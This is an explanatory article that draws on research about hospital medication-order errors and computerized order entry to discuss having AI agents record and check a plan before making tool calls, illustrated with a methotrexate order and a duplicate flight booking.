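# Recording and checking an AI agent's plan before it acts: lessons from medication orders

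## What does it mean to separate an instruction from its execution?

A medication order is a written instruction from a prescriber, usually a doctor, for a patient to receive a drug. In most hospitals, other people carry out the order. A pharmacist reviews it and supplies the drug, and then a nurse gives the drug to the patient. An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and making a series of tool calls, which are actions it takes through software, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking. Many agents go straight from a person's request to these actions. Some developers instead have the agent write a recorded plan, a statement of what it will do that is fixed before it acts and kept afterwards. A person or a program checks this plan before the agent acts. Hospitals have used a similar arrangement for decades, and researchers have counted the errors at each step.

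Suppose a doctor wants a patient with rheumatoid arthritis to take methotrexate once a week, but she picks the wrong frequency and the order reads "daily". Methotrexate can damage the bone marrow, and taking a weekly dose every day can kill. Similarly, a traveller who has accidentally booked the same flight twice might tell an agent to cancel the duplicate. The agent cancels the wrong booking, the one with his seat and connecting flight, and leaves the accidental one in place.

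### The path of a drug order

The sequence starts with prescribing, when the doctor chooses a drug, dose, route and frequency and signs an order. She may write the order on paper or enter it into structured fields on a computer, which is called order entry (or CPOE, for computerized provider order entry). Decision support, software that checks an order as the doctor enters it, may warn her of an allergy, an interaction or an unusual dose. If the order is on paper, a nurse or clerk then copies it onto the sheet nurses use when giving drugs. Order entry removes most of this copying, which is called transcription.

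A pharmacist then reviews the signed order before the drug leaves the pharmacy, a step called pharmacist verification. The pharmacy dispenses the drug, sending it to the ward with a label. The nurse checks the label against the administration record and the patient, gives the dose, and charts what she gave and when. Finally, doctors, nurses and pharmacists monitor blood levels, vital signs and laboratory results, and the doctor changes or stops the order if something looks wrong.

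At each handover, the next person works mainly from a document. The pharmacist did not hear the doctor explain the weekly dose to her patient, and he reads "daily" in the order.

Hospital researchers use standard terms for medication problems. A medication error is a preventable failure at any step from prescribing to administration, whether or not it harms anyone. Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, also count failures of monitoring. An adverse drug event is an injury caused by the use of a drug, with or without an error. In their example, a rash from ampicillin involves no error if the patient had no known allergy, but is preventable if the hospital knew of a penicillin allergy. A potential adverse drug event is an error that could have caused injury but did not. A patient given an overdose of acetaminophen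 may escape harm by luck, or a nurse may spot the overdose and correct it before the patient receives it, which makes it an intercepted error. For agents, an intercepted error is one that a person or system catches before the agent takes the action.

### Where harmful errors arise

In *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995) studied 4,031 adult admissions to 11 units of two Boston hospitals over six months and traced the errors behind preventable injuries. More than half of these errors occurred at ordering and about a third at administration. In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) used the same admissions but also counted errors that could have caused injury but did not, for a total of 334 errors. In this larger set, ordering and administration accounted for almost equal shares.

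Two later sources add monitoring as a separate step. *High rates of adverse drug events in a highly computerized hospital* (Nebeker, Hoffman and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 937 admissions to a Veterans Administration hospital that had already computerised both ordering and administration. *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), written for the World Health Organization, pooled studies from many countries.

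| Step | Bates and colleagues: errors behind preventable injuries | Leape and colleagues: actual and potential injuries | Leape and colleagues: share of each step's errors that staff intercepted | Nebeker and colleagues: errors linked to injuries | Panagioti and colleagues: pooled share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 56% | 39% | 48% | 61% | 53% |
| Transcription | 6% | 12% | 33% | 0% | 7% |
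| Dispensing | 4% | 11% | 34% | 1% | 4% |
| Administration | 34% | 38% | 2% | 13% | 22% |
| Monitoring | no separate count | no separate count | no separate count | 25% | 36% |

Ordering has the largest share in every column. The pooled figures add up to more than 100% because each comes from a different set of studies, 19 for ordering and only 6 for dispensing. The interval around the monitoring figure is wide, from 19% to 59%. The review's summary describes the figures as shares of preventable harm, while its results table refers to medication-related harm in general. All the columns give shares rather than rates, so when a hospital stops copying orders by hand, the share of every other step goes up even if people make no more mistakes at those steps.

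The third column of figures matters most for a comparison with agents. Staff intercepted 63 of the 130 ordering errors that Leape and colleagues found; nurses caught 55 and pharmacists 8. Staff intercepted two of the 126 administration errors. Several people will read an order before it affects the patient, whereas nobody is left to check the nurse who gives the drug. This is the plainest argument for making an agent write down its plan. But the figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from the document and how much from its readers, and a plan that nobody reads would provide only the document's share. The count also misses wrong doses that no one noticed or charted, because the investigators relied on staff reports and a daily review of charts.

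Leape and colleagues could attribute a single event to several stages, which affects how to read the table. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy sent it and a nurse gave it, they recorded three errors, because each of the three had a chance to stop it. They found errors at more than one stage in 55 of 264 events. By that rule, the daily methotrexate order, if it reached the patient, would count as an error by the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse.

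### From a request to a tool call

A basic agent has no such sequence. Its language model receives the person's request and a list of tools, each with a short description and the inputs it needs. The model produces structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

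For the duplicate booking, the first call might search the traveller's reservations and return two records with different reference numbers. The second call sends one of those numbers to the airline's cancellation function. Nearly all the difficulty of the task lies in choosing the right number, and the model makes that choice as it writes the second call. The airline cancels the booking a moment later, before anyone has had a chance to check the choice. The software may keep a log, but it shows only what the agent has already done.

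A developer could have the agent record its plan before it makes any calls, or after it has made calls that only read information. A plan written before any calls can hardly be more specific than the request to find both bookings and cancel the duplicate, because the agent does not yet have the reference numbers. After the read-only calls, the plan can give the numbers of the booking to cancel and the one to keep, which the traveller can compare with his own papers. A doctor, too, examines the patient before she writes the order. Once the plan is recorded, a runtime monitor, software that checks each tool call against rules just before it runs, can compare the call with the plan. Agent designs differ in who checks the plan and how much of it the agent may revise along the way.

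Some consumer agents no longer wait for a request and may send email or make purchases on their own once the user has connected the necessary accounts. There may then be no specific instruction to compare the action with, only a general permission that the user gave some time ago.

### Proposal, plan and order

Hospital software already has a vocabulary for the difference between intending an act and authorising it. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard that gives health records a common format, so that one system can read another's orders and test results. The standards organisation HL7 publishes it. Every request in FHIR carries a code for its intent, and HL7's *MedicationRequest Intent Codes* (2026), part of the draft of the next release, defines the main three as follows:

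- A proposal is a suggestion from someone or something that does not mean to make sure it happens. It gives no authority to act.
- A plan is "an intention to ensure something occurs without providing an authorization for others to act".
- An order is a request or demand that also carries the requester's authorisation for action.

Most of the remaining codes are varieties of order. An instance order authorises one occurrence, such as a single dose. A reflex order is an extra authorisation that a system generates automatically from an earlier order and its first results, such as a second blood test after an abnormal first one. Agents do something similar whenever they choose a next step from the output of the last, but in FHIR the reflex order must be based on a parent authorisation.

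In these terms, an agent's recorded plan remains a proposal or a plan until someone with the authority to do so approves it, and that approval creates an order. HL7's *Detailed Descriptions for the elements in the Request pattern*, part of the current published version, Release 5, states that the intent of a request is expected never to change after creation. To turn a proposal into an order, software should therefore create a new record with the new intent and link it to the old one, rather than change the code on the existing record. The only exception is a change in the level of detail. A record with the code "order" may later become a "filler order", the version held by the department that carries it out, and in rarer cases the change may go the other way. The draft of the next release, in HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, still marks the intent field as immutable.

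This protection is limited because, according to HL7's *Pattern Request*, also in Release 5, the standard itself imposes no rules on what else a user may alter. A generic server could accept a change to the patient, the quantity or the timing of an order that is already complete. HL7 expects most organisations to restrict such changes, but they have to add the restrictions themselves. An agent system could have the same gap. If the software locked the word "approved" but left the booking number editable, the approval would mean little, because the number could be changed afterwards.

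FHIR also records an action separately from the order for it. A request records what someone wants or authorises, while separate event records, which point back to the request, cover the action, who performed it and when. For a drug, these are a dispensing record and an administration record. In a ballot draft of the same page, HL7 gives its reasons for tracking progress separately. Some authorisations never lead to action. A laboratory may refuse an order, so that a second laboratory has to take it on, or a performer may carry out only part of it. The requester has often signed the order, too, and it would be awkward for someone downstream to revise a signed document just to report progress. A reviewer with both records can compare what the doctor authorised with what the nurse gave.

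A medication order does not necessarily trigger any action by itself. In HL7's draft, an order becomes actionable when it is tagged that way, when a separate task record accompanies it, or when the local workflow treats it as actionable. HL7 also describes an arrangement in which the performing system polls for new orders at intervals, and warns that the system may not notice when the requester cancels one. An agent that reads its plan once and then works from memory could likewise miss that its user had withdrawn the plan.

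### Capture errors and execution errors

When the intention, the written order and the act are separate, errors can arise in two places. A capture error occurs when the order or plan does not match what the person meant. An execution error occurs when a person or an agent does not carry out the order or plan as written.

The methotrexate case is a capture error. A pharmacist who sends tablets for every day and a nurse who gives them both carry out the order exactly, so comparing the administration record with the order would reveal no discrepancy. Catching the error requires knowledge from outside the order, such as that patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week. An execution error could cause the same overdose if the doctor wrote "weekly" and a clerk copied it as "daily". Leape and colleagues recorded wrong-frequency errors of both kinds. Of the 20 they found, 8 arose at ordering,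 10 at transcription and 2 at administration.

A recorded plan can show whether the error in the flight case was one of execution or capture. It looks like an execution error, since the traveller asked for the right thing and the agent did the wrong one. It is one if the plan gives the number of the accidental booking and the agent sends the other number to the airline. A runtime monitor that compares the two numbers could stop this. But the plan may already contain the wrong number, because "the duplicate" did not settle which of two bookings the traveller meant. The error is then one of capture, and the monitor finds a match. Only someone who knows which booking the traveller wants to keep can see the problem. Without a plan, both errors may leave only the same cancelled booking as evidence.

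Some harmful orders fit neither definition. A doctor who does not know that her patient's kidneys have failed may order potassium, intend that order, and have it carried out correctly. Leape and colleagues attributed 60% of ordering errors to a lack of knowledge about the drug or the patient, and only 11% to slips and memory lapses. Capture errors are therefore probably the smaller part of the ordering share in the table. Writing the order down may still help with the rest, since a pharmacist can check it against the laboratory results. A traveller can make the same kind of mistake by asking an agent to cancel a booking he will need, and a checker would have to know something about his plans for the week to catch it.

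Recording and checking a plan gives someone a chance to catch all these kinds of errors before the agent acts. But recording it can also introduce errors, such as a wrong dosing frequency or booking number. Checking takes time, during which a patient may go without a drug or a fare may rise. People who handle the plan later may also look at it less closely because it has already passed a check. For both hospitals and agents, the added step is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

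## Which errors does a structured medication order prevent?

A doctor who writes an order on paper can leave out the route, abbreviate a drug's name in a way that the nurse misreads, or ask for a tablet strength that nobody makes. Order entry rules out some of these errors and makes others less likely. There is strong evidence that it reduces faulty orders and weaker evidence that it reduces injuries to patients.

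### What each feature does

*An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues, 2015) compared orders in a Paris orthopaedic unit before and after the unit switched from handwritten to computerized orders. The share of prescribed drugs with a prescribing error was 30.1% of 1,593 with handwritten orders and 2.4% of 1,388 with computerized ones.

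More than half of the 479 errors in paper orders were unclear orders, which were illegible, ambiguous or abbreviated. In the new system, doctors picked the drug from a menu, so the nurse read a printed name, and unclear orders disappeared. Another 135 paper orders gave no route for a drug that can be given by more than one, and 48 gave no dose. The new software rejected any order that lacked a dose, route or frequency, and these omissions disappeared too.

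Menus also limit the values a doctor can choose. Hernandez and colleagues called a dosage "incorrect" if it did not exist or if nurses could not easily prepare it from the products on sale. Such dosages fell from 2.4% to 0.6% of drugs. A doctor could still choose a real dose that was wrong for the patient.

Removing the need to copy orders by hand also prevents errors. Van Doormaal, van den Bemt and colleagues studied two Dutch hospitals where nurses had copied each handwritten order onto an administration chart (*The Influence that Electronic Prescribing Has on Medication Errors*, 2009). When the copying stopped, the share of orders with a transcription error fell by about 15 percentage points. One hospital printed each order as a label, and some transcription errors remained there because nurses occasionally stuck a label on the wrong chart.

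Decision support uses information from outside the order, so it can catch an order that is complete and legible but would still hurt the patient. In Paris, doctors could override every alert. Pharmacists there also began to check all orders when the software arrived, which may explain part of the fall in wrong doses. The clearer orders helped less with the later steps. Nurses gave fewer drugs that nobody had ordered, but they left out about one dose in ten both before and after the change.

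An AI agent already has some of the advantages that the Paris unit gained. Its tool calls are typed text in named fields, the tool will usually reject a call that lacks a required input, and nobody copies the call by hand. The agent could still benefit from limits on permitted values and checks against other information.

### Two studies in Boston

In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) recorded errors on six medical and surgical units at Brigham and Women's Hospital for six months while doctors still wrote orders on paper. After the hospital introduced computerized order entry, they recorded errors for another nine months on the same units and two more. The system checked dose ranges and showed relevant laboratory results while the doctor was ordering.

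The researchers counted serious errors that nobody intercepted and that caused an injury or could have. On the original six units, these errors fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). In the second phase, half the units, chosen at random, also had a team programme that changed the pharmacists' role, but it added no benefit.

About six sevenths of the improvement in the total came from errors that could have injured a patient but did not. These errors fell by 84%, from 5.99 to 0.98. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.37). If only luck decided which errors injured patients, both figures should have fallen by about the same proportion. There may have been too few injuries to show the true effect, or the errors that injure patients may differ in kind from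 those that order entry stops.

In a separate, longer study published in 1999, the Boston group counted errors on three medical units for seven to ten weeks in each of four years, once before order entry and three times afterwards, as the hospital made the system more sophisticated. They did not count missed doses. The table gives rates per 1,000 patient-days.

| | Paper | Order entry, period 1 | Order entry, period 2 | Order entry, period 3 |
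|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors except missed doses | 142 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 26.6 |
| Dose errors | 47.5 | 34.3 | 63.9 | 21.3 |
| Frequency errors | 25.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Route errors | 14.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Drug given despite a documented allergy, or ordered despite one | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Potential adverse drug events, intercepted | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |
| Potential adverse drug events, not intercepted | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
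| All adverse drug events | 14.7 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The overall error rate fell by 81%. Frequency and route errors dropped as soon as order entry began and stayed low. There were ten allergy errors with paper orders and two in the three later periods combined.

However, the rate of dose errors rose in period 2 and was higher than on paper. Potassium chloride, which doctors use to correct low potassium, was involved in 101 of the 114 dose errors in that period and 77 of the 90 in period 1. Orders for this drug need unusual detail because even a correct total amount can cause a fatal heart rhythm if it is infused too fast. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, advises staff to refuse an order for intravenous potassium chloride that has no instructions for dilution and infusion rate.

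The problem lay in the hospital's ordering screens for potassium chloride. Staff evidently caught nearly all the faulty orders, since intercepted potential adverse drug events almost quadrupled while those that reached patients kept falling. After the hospital revised the screens, the researchers found no potassium chloride dose errors in period 3. Doctors writing orders on paper make mistakes individually, but a badly designed screen can lead many doctors into the same mistake, and correcting the screen removes it for all of them. A standard template for agents' plans could likewise repeat one error across many plans, and correcting the template could stop it.

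Other dose errors became more common despite the revised screens, even as the total fell. There were 13 in each of the first two periods with order entry and 40 in the third. Injuries, including those that involved no error, fell by about a third (last row of the table), but the counts were 25 with paper orders and 18 in the final period, so this too could be chance.

### Better controls

Both Boston studies compared a hospital with its own past, so other changes in the hospital over the same months could have affected the results. *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors* (Colpaert, Claus and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by comparing paper and computerized order entry at the same time, in a surgical intensive care unit in Ghent, Belgium. An independent nurse randomly assigned patients to eight beds with order entry or fourteen beds with paper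 charts, and the same doctors rotated through both. A pharmacist then checked 2,510 prescriptions.

The pharmacist found errors in 27.0% of prescriptions written on paper and 3.4% of those written on the computer. Minor errors with no potential for harm made up three quarters of the difference, with 225 on paper and 9 on the computer. More dangerous errors were also less common on the computer. There were 48 potentially harmful errors that reached the patient without causing injury on paper and 21 on the computer, and there were 12 injuries on paper and 2 on the computer.

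Besides requiring doctors to fill in fields, the Ghent system displayed the most common prescription for the drug they chose, including the dose, and alternative schedules for patients with kidney or liver failure. For the antibiotic vancomycin, doctors picked either a loading dose or a dose "according to plasma level" and had nothing to adjust. This may be why patients with kidney failure had fewer serious errors with computer orders (12) than with paper orders (35). But the system still accepted infusion orders without a rate, and some doctors left the rate out.

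The two injuries with computerized orders came from overdoses, one of an antibiotic and one of vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The vasopressin overdose cut the blood supply to the patient's heart. Colpaert and colleagues concluded that their system could not have prevented either injury. Their trial was small, with 80 patient-days in each group. The injury rate with paper orders was 150 per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 10 to 19 in earlier studies, so other hospitals should not expect the same reduction.

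Another weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that the error rate may already be falling before the change. Van Doormaal and colleagues addressed this with an interrupted time series. They followed about 1,200 patients on four wards for five months before order entry and five months after it, fitted a trend line to the months of paper orders, and tested whether the figures departed suddenly from that line at the changeover.

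The share of orders with at least one error fell from 55% to 17%, with an estimated immediate drop of 40 percentage points. The share of patients with a preventable injury fell from 15.5% to 7.3%, but it had already been falling by about four percentage points a month while doctors were still writing orders by hand. After allowing for that trend, the researchers estimated that the changeover lowered the share by only 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 14.7.

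An interval that wide is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. The trend is also doubtful, because the fitted line starts at 28% and would reach zero in about seven months, a pace that could not have continued for long.

Administrative errors, such as an unreadable order or a missing route, fell by 30 points and dosing errors by 13, but therapeutic errors did not fall. Therapeutic errors include interactions, drugs unsuited to the patient's other conditions, and missing laboratory checks. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that these errors were the most strongly associated with injury. The two hospitals' decision support warned only of overdoses, allergies and drug interactions, and used a database designed for community pharmacies.

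### Pooled estimates

*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) combined studies of adults in hospital. With computerized order entry, medication errors occurred at 46% of the rate with paper orders (16 studies, 95% confidence interval 35% to 60%), and preventable injuries from medication occurred at 47% (6 studies, 31% to 71%). Where the original studies allowed it, the review excluded illegible and incomplete orders, so clearer and more complete orders alone cannot explain the result.

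This is the best evidence that order entry protects patients as well as improving their orders. However, 13 of the 16 studies were before-and-after comparisons. Nuckols and colleagues treated the Dutch study as one of these, so their injury estimate includes the full halving of injuries on the Dutch wards, although van Doormaal's team could not attribute that drop to the software. Systems with decision support did not reduce errors significantly more than systems without it, but this compares different hospitals with different starting points.

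Later randomised evidence is less encouraging. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, ran a trial in an Australian children's hospital where groups of wards switched from paper to the system in random order. In the first 70 days after the switch, clinical prescribing errors, such as a wrong dose or drug, did not fall, and potentially harmful errors rose by 62%. Injuries from errors were rare, at 2.7 per 1,000 patient-days on paper and 3.1 in the first 70 days, a difference that could be due to chance.

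A year after the switch, clinical prescribing errors were 36% below the paper rate, but potentially harmful errors were only back to about their old level (7% lower, with an interval from 28% lower to 19% higher). This later comparison was an ordinary before-and-after one. It suggests that a hospital that measures results in the first few weeks could miss the benefit, and that total errors can fall a lot without a similar fall in dangerous ones.

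Colin, Octaviany and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, pooled only randomised trials and estimated a 15% reduction in medication errors. They also estimated a 23% reduction in adverse drug events, but the interval ran from a 45% reduction to a 10% increase. Eight of the twelve trials they found tested decision support, including calculators for insulin doses, and only Westbrook's compared a full ordering system with handwritten charts. Colin and colleagues removed three trials because their results differed so much from the rest. With those trials included, the reduction in errors was 30%. The 15% estimate does not contradict the earlier finding that errors halved, because it mostly concerns a different intervention.

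The largest pooled effect is for cancer drugs. *Impact of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, a review that searched the literature up to August 2019, combined eight studies and found 81% fewer chemotherapy errors with order entry. Chemotherapy often follows fixed protocols that software can store as templates, which may explain some of the difference.

All counts of "potentially harmful" errors depend on someone's judgement of what might have happened. In *Prescribing errors in children*, a before-and-after study of order entry, reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.158, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Injuries are in principle a more reliable measure, but they are rare, and reviewers must still decide whether an error caused them.

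### What the fields leave out

In *The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors*, Bobb, Gleason and colleagues (2004) examined errors in paper orders and judged which ones order entry would have prevented. For one week in 2002, pharmacists at a 700-bed Chicago hospital saved every order with a prescribing error that they had to correct. They found 1,111 errors among 17,808 orders. The investigators judged that order entry was likely to prevent 64.4% of these errors and unlikely to prevent 13.2%. Whether it would prevent the other 22.4% depended on the system's features.

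They rated about 80% of the errors with no potential for harm as likely preventable. The share was 43% for the 128 errors that would probably have injured the patient, and 22% for another 214 that would have required extra monitoring or treatment to avoid harm. The next table combines the last two groups and shows some of the error types and causes.

| | Number of errors | Likely preventable | Possibly preventable | Unlikely to be preventable |
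|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of error** | | | | |
| Wrong or missing formulation | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Drug allergy | 22 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Frequency | 69 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Dose | 134 | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Wrong drug | 22 | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| **Cause of error** | | | | |
| Doctor lacked knowledge of the drug | 219 | 23% | 58% | 18% |
| Doctor lacked knowledge of the patient | 50 | 16% | 16% | 68% |

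A menu works well against formulation errors because it can list each version of a drug separately and make the doctor choose. For example, a doctor may write "diltiazem 240 mg daily" and mean the slow-release version of this heart drug, but the same dose in the immediate-release version could cause a severe drop in blood pressure. Dose errors are harder to prevent because the right dose may depend on the patient's age, weight and kidney function. Software can catch these errors only if it has those figures and a rule for using them, which is why Bobb and colleagues rated so many as possibly preventable.

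These ratings cover only errors that pharmacists caught, and they are predictions by people who were helping to design the hospital's own system. But the ratings fit the results from Boston and the Netherlands, where order entry had its clearest effect on errors that seldom injured anyone.

The errors that order entry was not expected to prevent often involved facts that nobody had entered. One patient had been taking 400 mg of the HIV drug ritonavir twice a day at home, but the hospital doctor ordered 200 mg. Another doctor ordered two drugs but meant the patient to have one of them, the cancer drug carmustine, only if she could not swallow the other. Both doctors' orders could pass a check for empty fields. In Ghent, the only allergy error occurred in a computer order, because staff had noted the allergy in the patient's chart but not in the ordering system.

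A required field can even hide that the doctor does not know the answer. On paper, a doctor who knows only the name of a patient's usual medicine can write that down, and the missing dose prompts a nurse or pharmacist to find out the rest. Bobb's team warned that if the software rejects a partial order, the doctor may forget the drug.

Decision support could catch the "daily" methotrexate order if the hospital had written a rule for the drug in advance and the doctor had entered the diagnosis. Nobody can write such a rule for the traveller's two bookings. The agent has to ask him which one to keep, or consult something like his calendar, before checking the plan can help.

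## Which errors does order entry introduce?

With order entry, a doctor mostly picks the drug, dose and frequency from lists or accepts what the software has filled in, rather than writing them out as she would on paper. If she picks wrongly, the order looks as clear and complete as a correct one. Researchers have described in detail how such errors arise, but they know less about how often the errors injure patients.

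### What doctors in Philadelphia reported

The best-known list of these errors comes from a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia that had used the same ordering system since 1997. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues interviewed staff, held five focus groups with doctors in training, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They then surveyed the doctors in training who regularly ordered drugs, and 261 of them, nearly 90%, responded.

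The team identified 22 ways the system made errors more likely. Ten arose because information was scattered across computer systems that did not share it, and the other twelve because the software's rules did not fit the way staff worked. Over the previous three months, 55% of the doctors had trouble telling which patient they were ordering for, and 92% had difficulty entering an unusual order. The study's abstract gives a figure of three quarters for each risk, but this is roughly the average of eight answers that ranged from 51% to 92%.

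David Bates, who led the Boston trials of order entry, objected to the study in a commentary, *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors* (2005). He pointed out that the team had measured perceptions of errors rather than actual errors, and had not counted the errors that the software prevented. The study therefore could not show whether the error rate had gone up or down. His own group had counted both kinds and still found a large net fall. He added that the software in the study dated from the 1960s and was probably worse than most.

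Koppel's team had already acknowledged that they could not tell whether the system was better or worse than paper without a direct comparison. In *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005), which reported the dispute, Koppel agreed that many newer systems had fewer of these problems but said that they had introduced others. Bates was right that the study gives no error rate, but the mechanisms it describes can be real even if nobody knows how common they are. Doctors have since described several of them in newer systems.

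### How a wrong order gets into the system

Order entry lets a doctor select the wrong item from a menu. In a London intensive care unit, a doctor meant to order 7 mg of diamorphine, a strong opioid, but selected 7 mg per kilogram of body weight, which could have been a 70-fold overdose. *Medication errors* (Shulman, Singer and colleagues, 2005) reports that staff noticed before anyone gave the drug. The mistake took only one wrong selection on the menu, whereas a doctor writing the order by hand would have had to add "/kg".

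Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at an English hospital. Eighteen of them mentioned picking the wrong item from a list. Sometimes the wrong item was a drug listed just above or below the intended one but with an entirely different use. The software also suggested drug names after the first few letters, and prescribers could easily accept the wrong one. One junior doctor said of prescribing on paper, "when you are doing written prescribing, you know what you're writing".

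Doctors can enter an order in the wrong patient's record. A senior doctor at the same hospital described having one patient's record open when a nurse reported that another patient had a heart rate of 200. The doctor ordered a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, in the open record. In Philadelphia, some screens did not show the patient's name, and a doctor could place orders at a terminal where a colleague was still logged in.

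*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to count orders placed for the wrong patient without relying on staff to report them. Software looked for orders that a doctor cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers phoned the doctors and found that 170 of 223 such events were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that doctors in four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in one year. This was 58 per 100,000 orders and affected one inpatient in 37, according to *Our Impact*, Columbia University's summary of the group's work. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year in an average hospital.

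The method finds only mistakes that doctors quickly noticed and corrected, so it misses the ones most likely to reach a patient. It also gives no comparable figure for paper orders, but it does find enough mistakes to test remedies. Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of two identity checks or to no extra check. Having to click to confirm the patient's name, sex and age reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, while having to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering reduced them by 40%.

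Limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time did not help in a later trial described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do electronic health records cause patient mixups*. Half of the 3,356 clinicians had this limit, and their error rate was similar to that of the others, who could open up to four records. Making patients easier to tell apart may work better. When a newborn unit replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with "Wendysgirl Jackson", using the mother's first name, the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, although this was a before-and-after comparison.

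**An unsuitable default.** One patient in the English hospital was taking 10 mg of the muscle relaxant baclofen once a day as a tablet. The patient had trouble swallowing, so the doctors switched to a liquid, and the software filled in its usual dose for the liquid, 5 mg three times a day. This raised the daily total by half, though nobody had decided to raise it. In Philadelphia, the screen displayed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors sometimes mistook these for dosing advice. If the pharmacy stocked a drug only as 10 mg tablets, some doctors took 10 mg for the usual dose even when it was 20 or 30 mg.

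The methotrexate order could also go wrong because of a default. Suppose the form for tablets opens with "once daily" already filled in, because patients take most tablets once a day. The doctor chooses methotrexate, enters the right dose, sees that no field is empty and signs. If she had forgotten the frequency on paper, she would have left a blank for the nurse to ask about, but the software has filled in a dangerous frequency. A form that opened with "once weekly" for methotrexate would prevent this error, though that frequency would be wrong for some cancer treatments.

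*Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures* (Adelman, 2022) shows roughly how many errors arise from slips like this one. Adelman's team looked for orders that a doctor cancelled and then re-entered for the same patient with one detail changed, and asked the doctors why. Most of the wrong doses, frequencies and routes (62% to 69%) were what the doctor had meant to order at the time. The doctor had often failed to adjust the order for factors such as the patient's weight or laboratory results. By contrast, slips or memory lapses accounted for 97% of wrong-patient orders and 70% of the errors in which a doctor ordered a drug on a fixed schedule instead of "as needed", or the reverse. Some of these scheduling errors came from a default that nobody had changed. Better screens could prevent many of these slips but would be less effective against wrong doses that doctors intend. The percentages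 are approximate because the team interviewed only doctors it could reach during office hours.

**Information split across screens.** Doctors in Philadelphia might need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. Starting a new dose and cancelling the old one were separate steps, so a doctor who did only the first could leave the patient receiving both doses. Approval for many antibiotics ran out after three days, and the reminder to renew it was a sticker on the paper chart, which doctors ordering on a computer often did not see. Of the doctors surveyed, 83% had seen a patient's antibiotics lapse because renewal was unintentionally delayed. One patient went six days without a drug to prevent organ rejection because the order for it, which was not on the hospital's standard list, never reached the pharmacy.

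Easier access to the ordering system can also cause duplicate orders. A researcher interviewed in *Fewer duplicate orders with CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist) described intensive care rounds on which several doctors and a pharmacist each stood at a computer. Any of them could enter the order the group had just discussed, whereas only one person used to write in the paper chart.

Most order entry systems let the doctor add a free-text comment, which can contradict the order's fields. For example, she might select warfarin 5 mg daily in the fields and type "2.5 mg on Tuesdays" in the comment. A person who reads both can see the problem, but software that works only from the fields will schedule 5 mg every day.

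Singh, Mani and colleagues (2009), in *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, asked pharmacists at a veterans' hospital in Houston to report such contradictions over four months. The pharmacists reported 532 in 55,992 new prescriptions (just under 1%), most often about the dose. About a fifth could have caused moderate to severe harm. The researchers also read a random sample of 491 prescriptions with comments and found contradictions in 26. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Inconsistent communication within CPOE poses significant safety risks* (2009), the pharmacists had reported none of the 26. They may have corrected some without reporting them, but a count based on their reports alone would have been too low.

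Doctors often use comments for information that has its own field. U.S. Pharmacist (2016) describes a study of electronic prescriptions sent to American community pharmacies, in which 66.1% of 26,341 free-text notes contained such information. Removing the comment box would prevent contradictions between comments and fields, but some orders do not fit the fields, and doctors would then have nowhere to explain them.

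### Fewer errors, but some dangerous ones

The London team compared error rates before and after their unit changed from paper to an order entry system without decision support. The unit's pharmacist checked every order on 9 days before the change and on 17 days after it. The share of orders with an error fell from 6.7% (of 1,036) to 4.8% (of 2,429), and continued to fall as staff gained experience.

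However, the three errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient were all in computer orders. One was the diamorphine order. In the other two, one doctor ordered the ordinary form of the antifungal drug amphotericin at a dose meant for another form, and another ordered daily vancomycin for a patient with kidney failure. Staff intercepted all three. Two other computer orders did harm patients. One was for an overdose of an antibiotic. In the other, a patient missed the first dose of an anti-seizure drug because the prescriber had not completed the step that activated the order.

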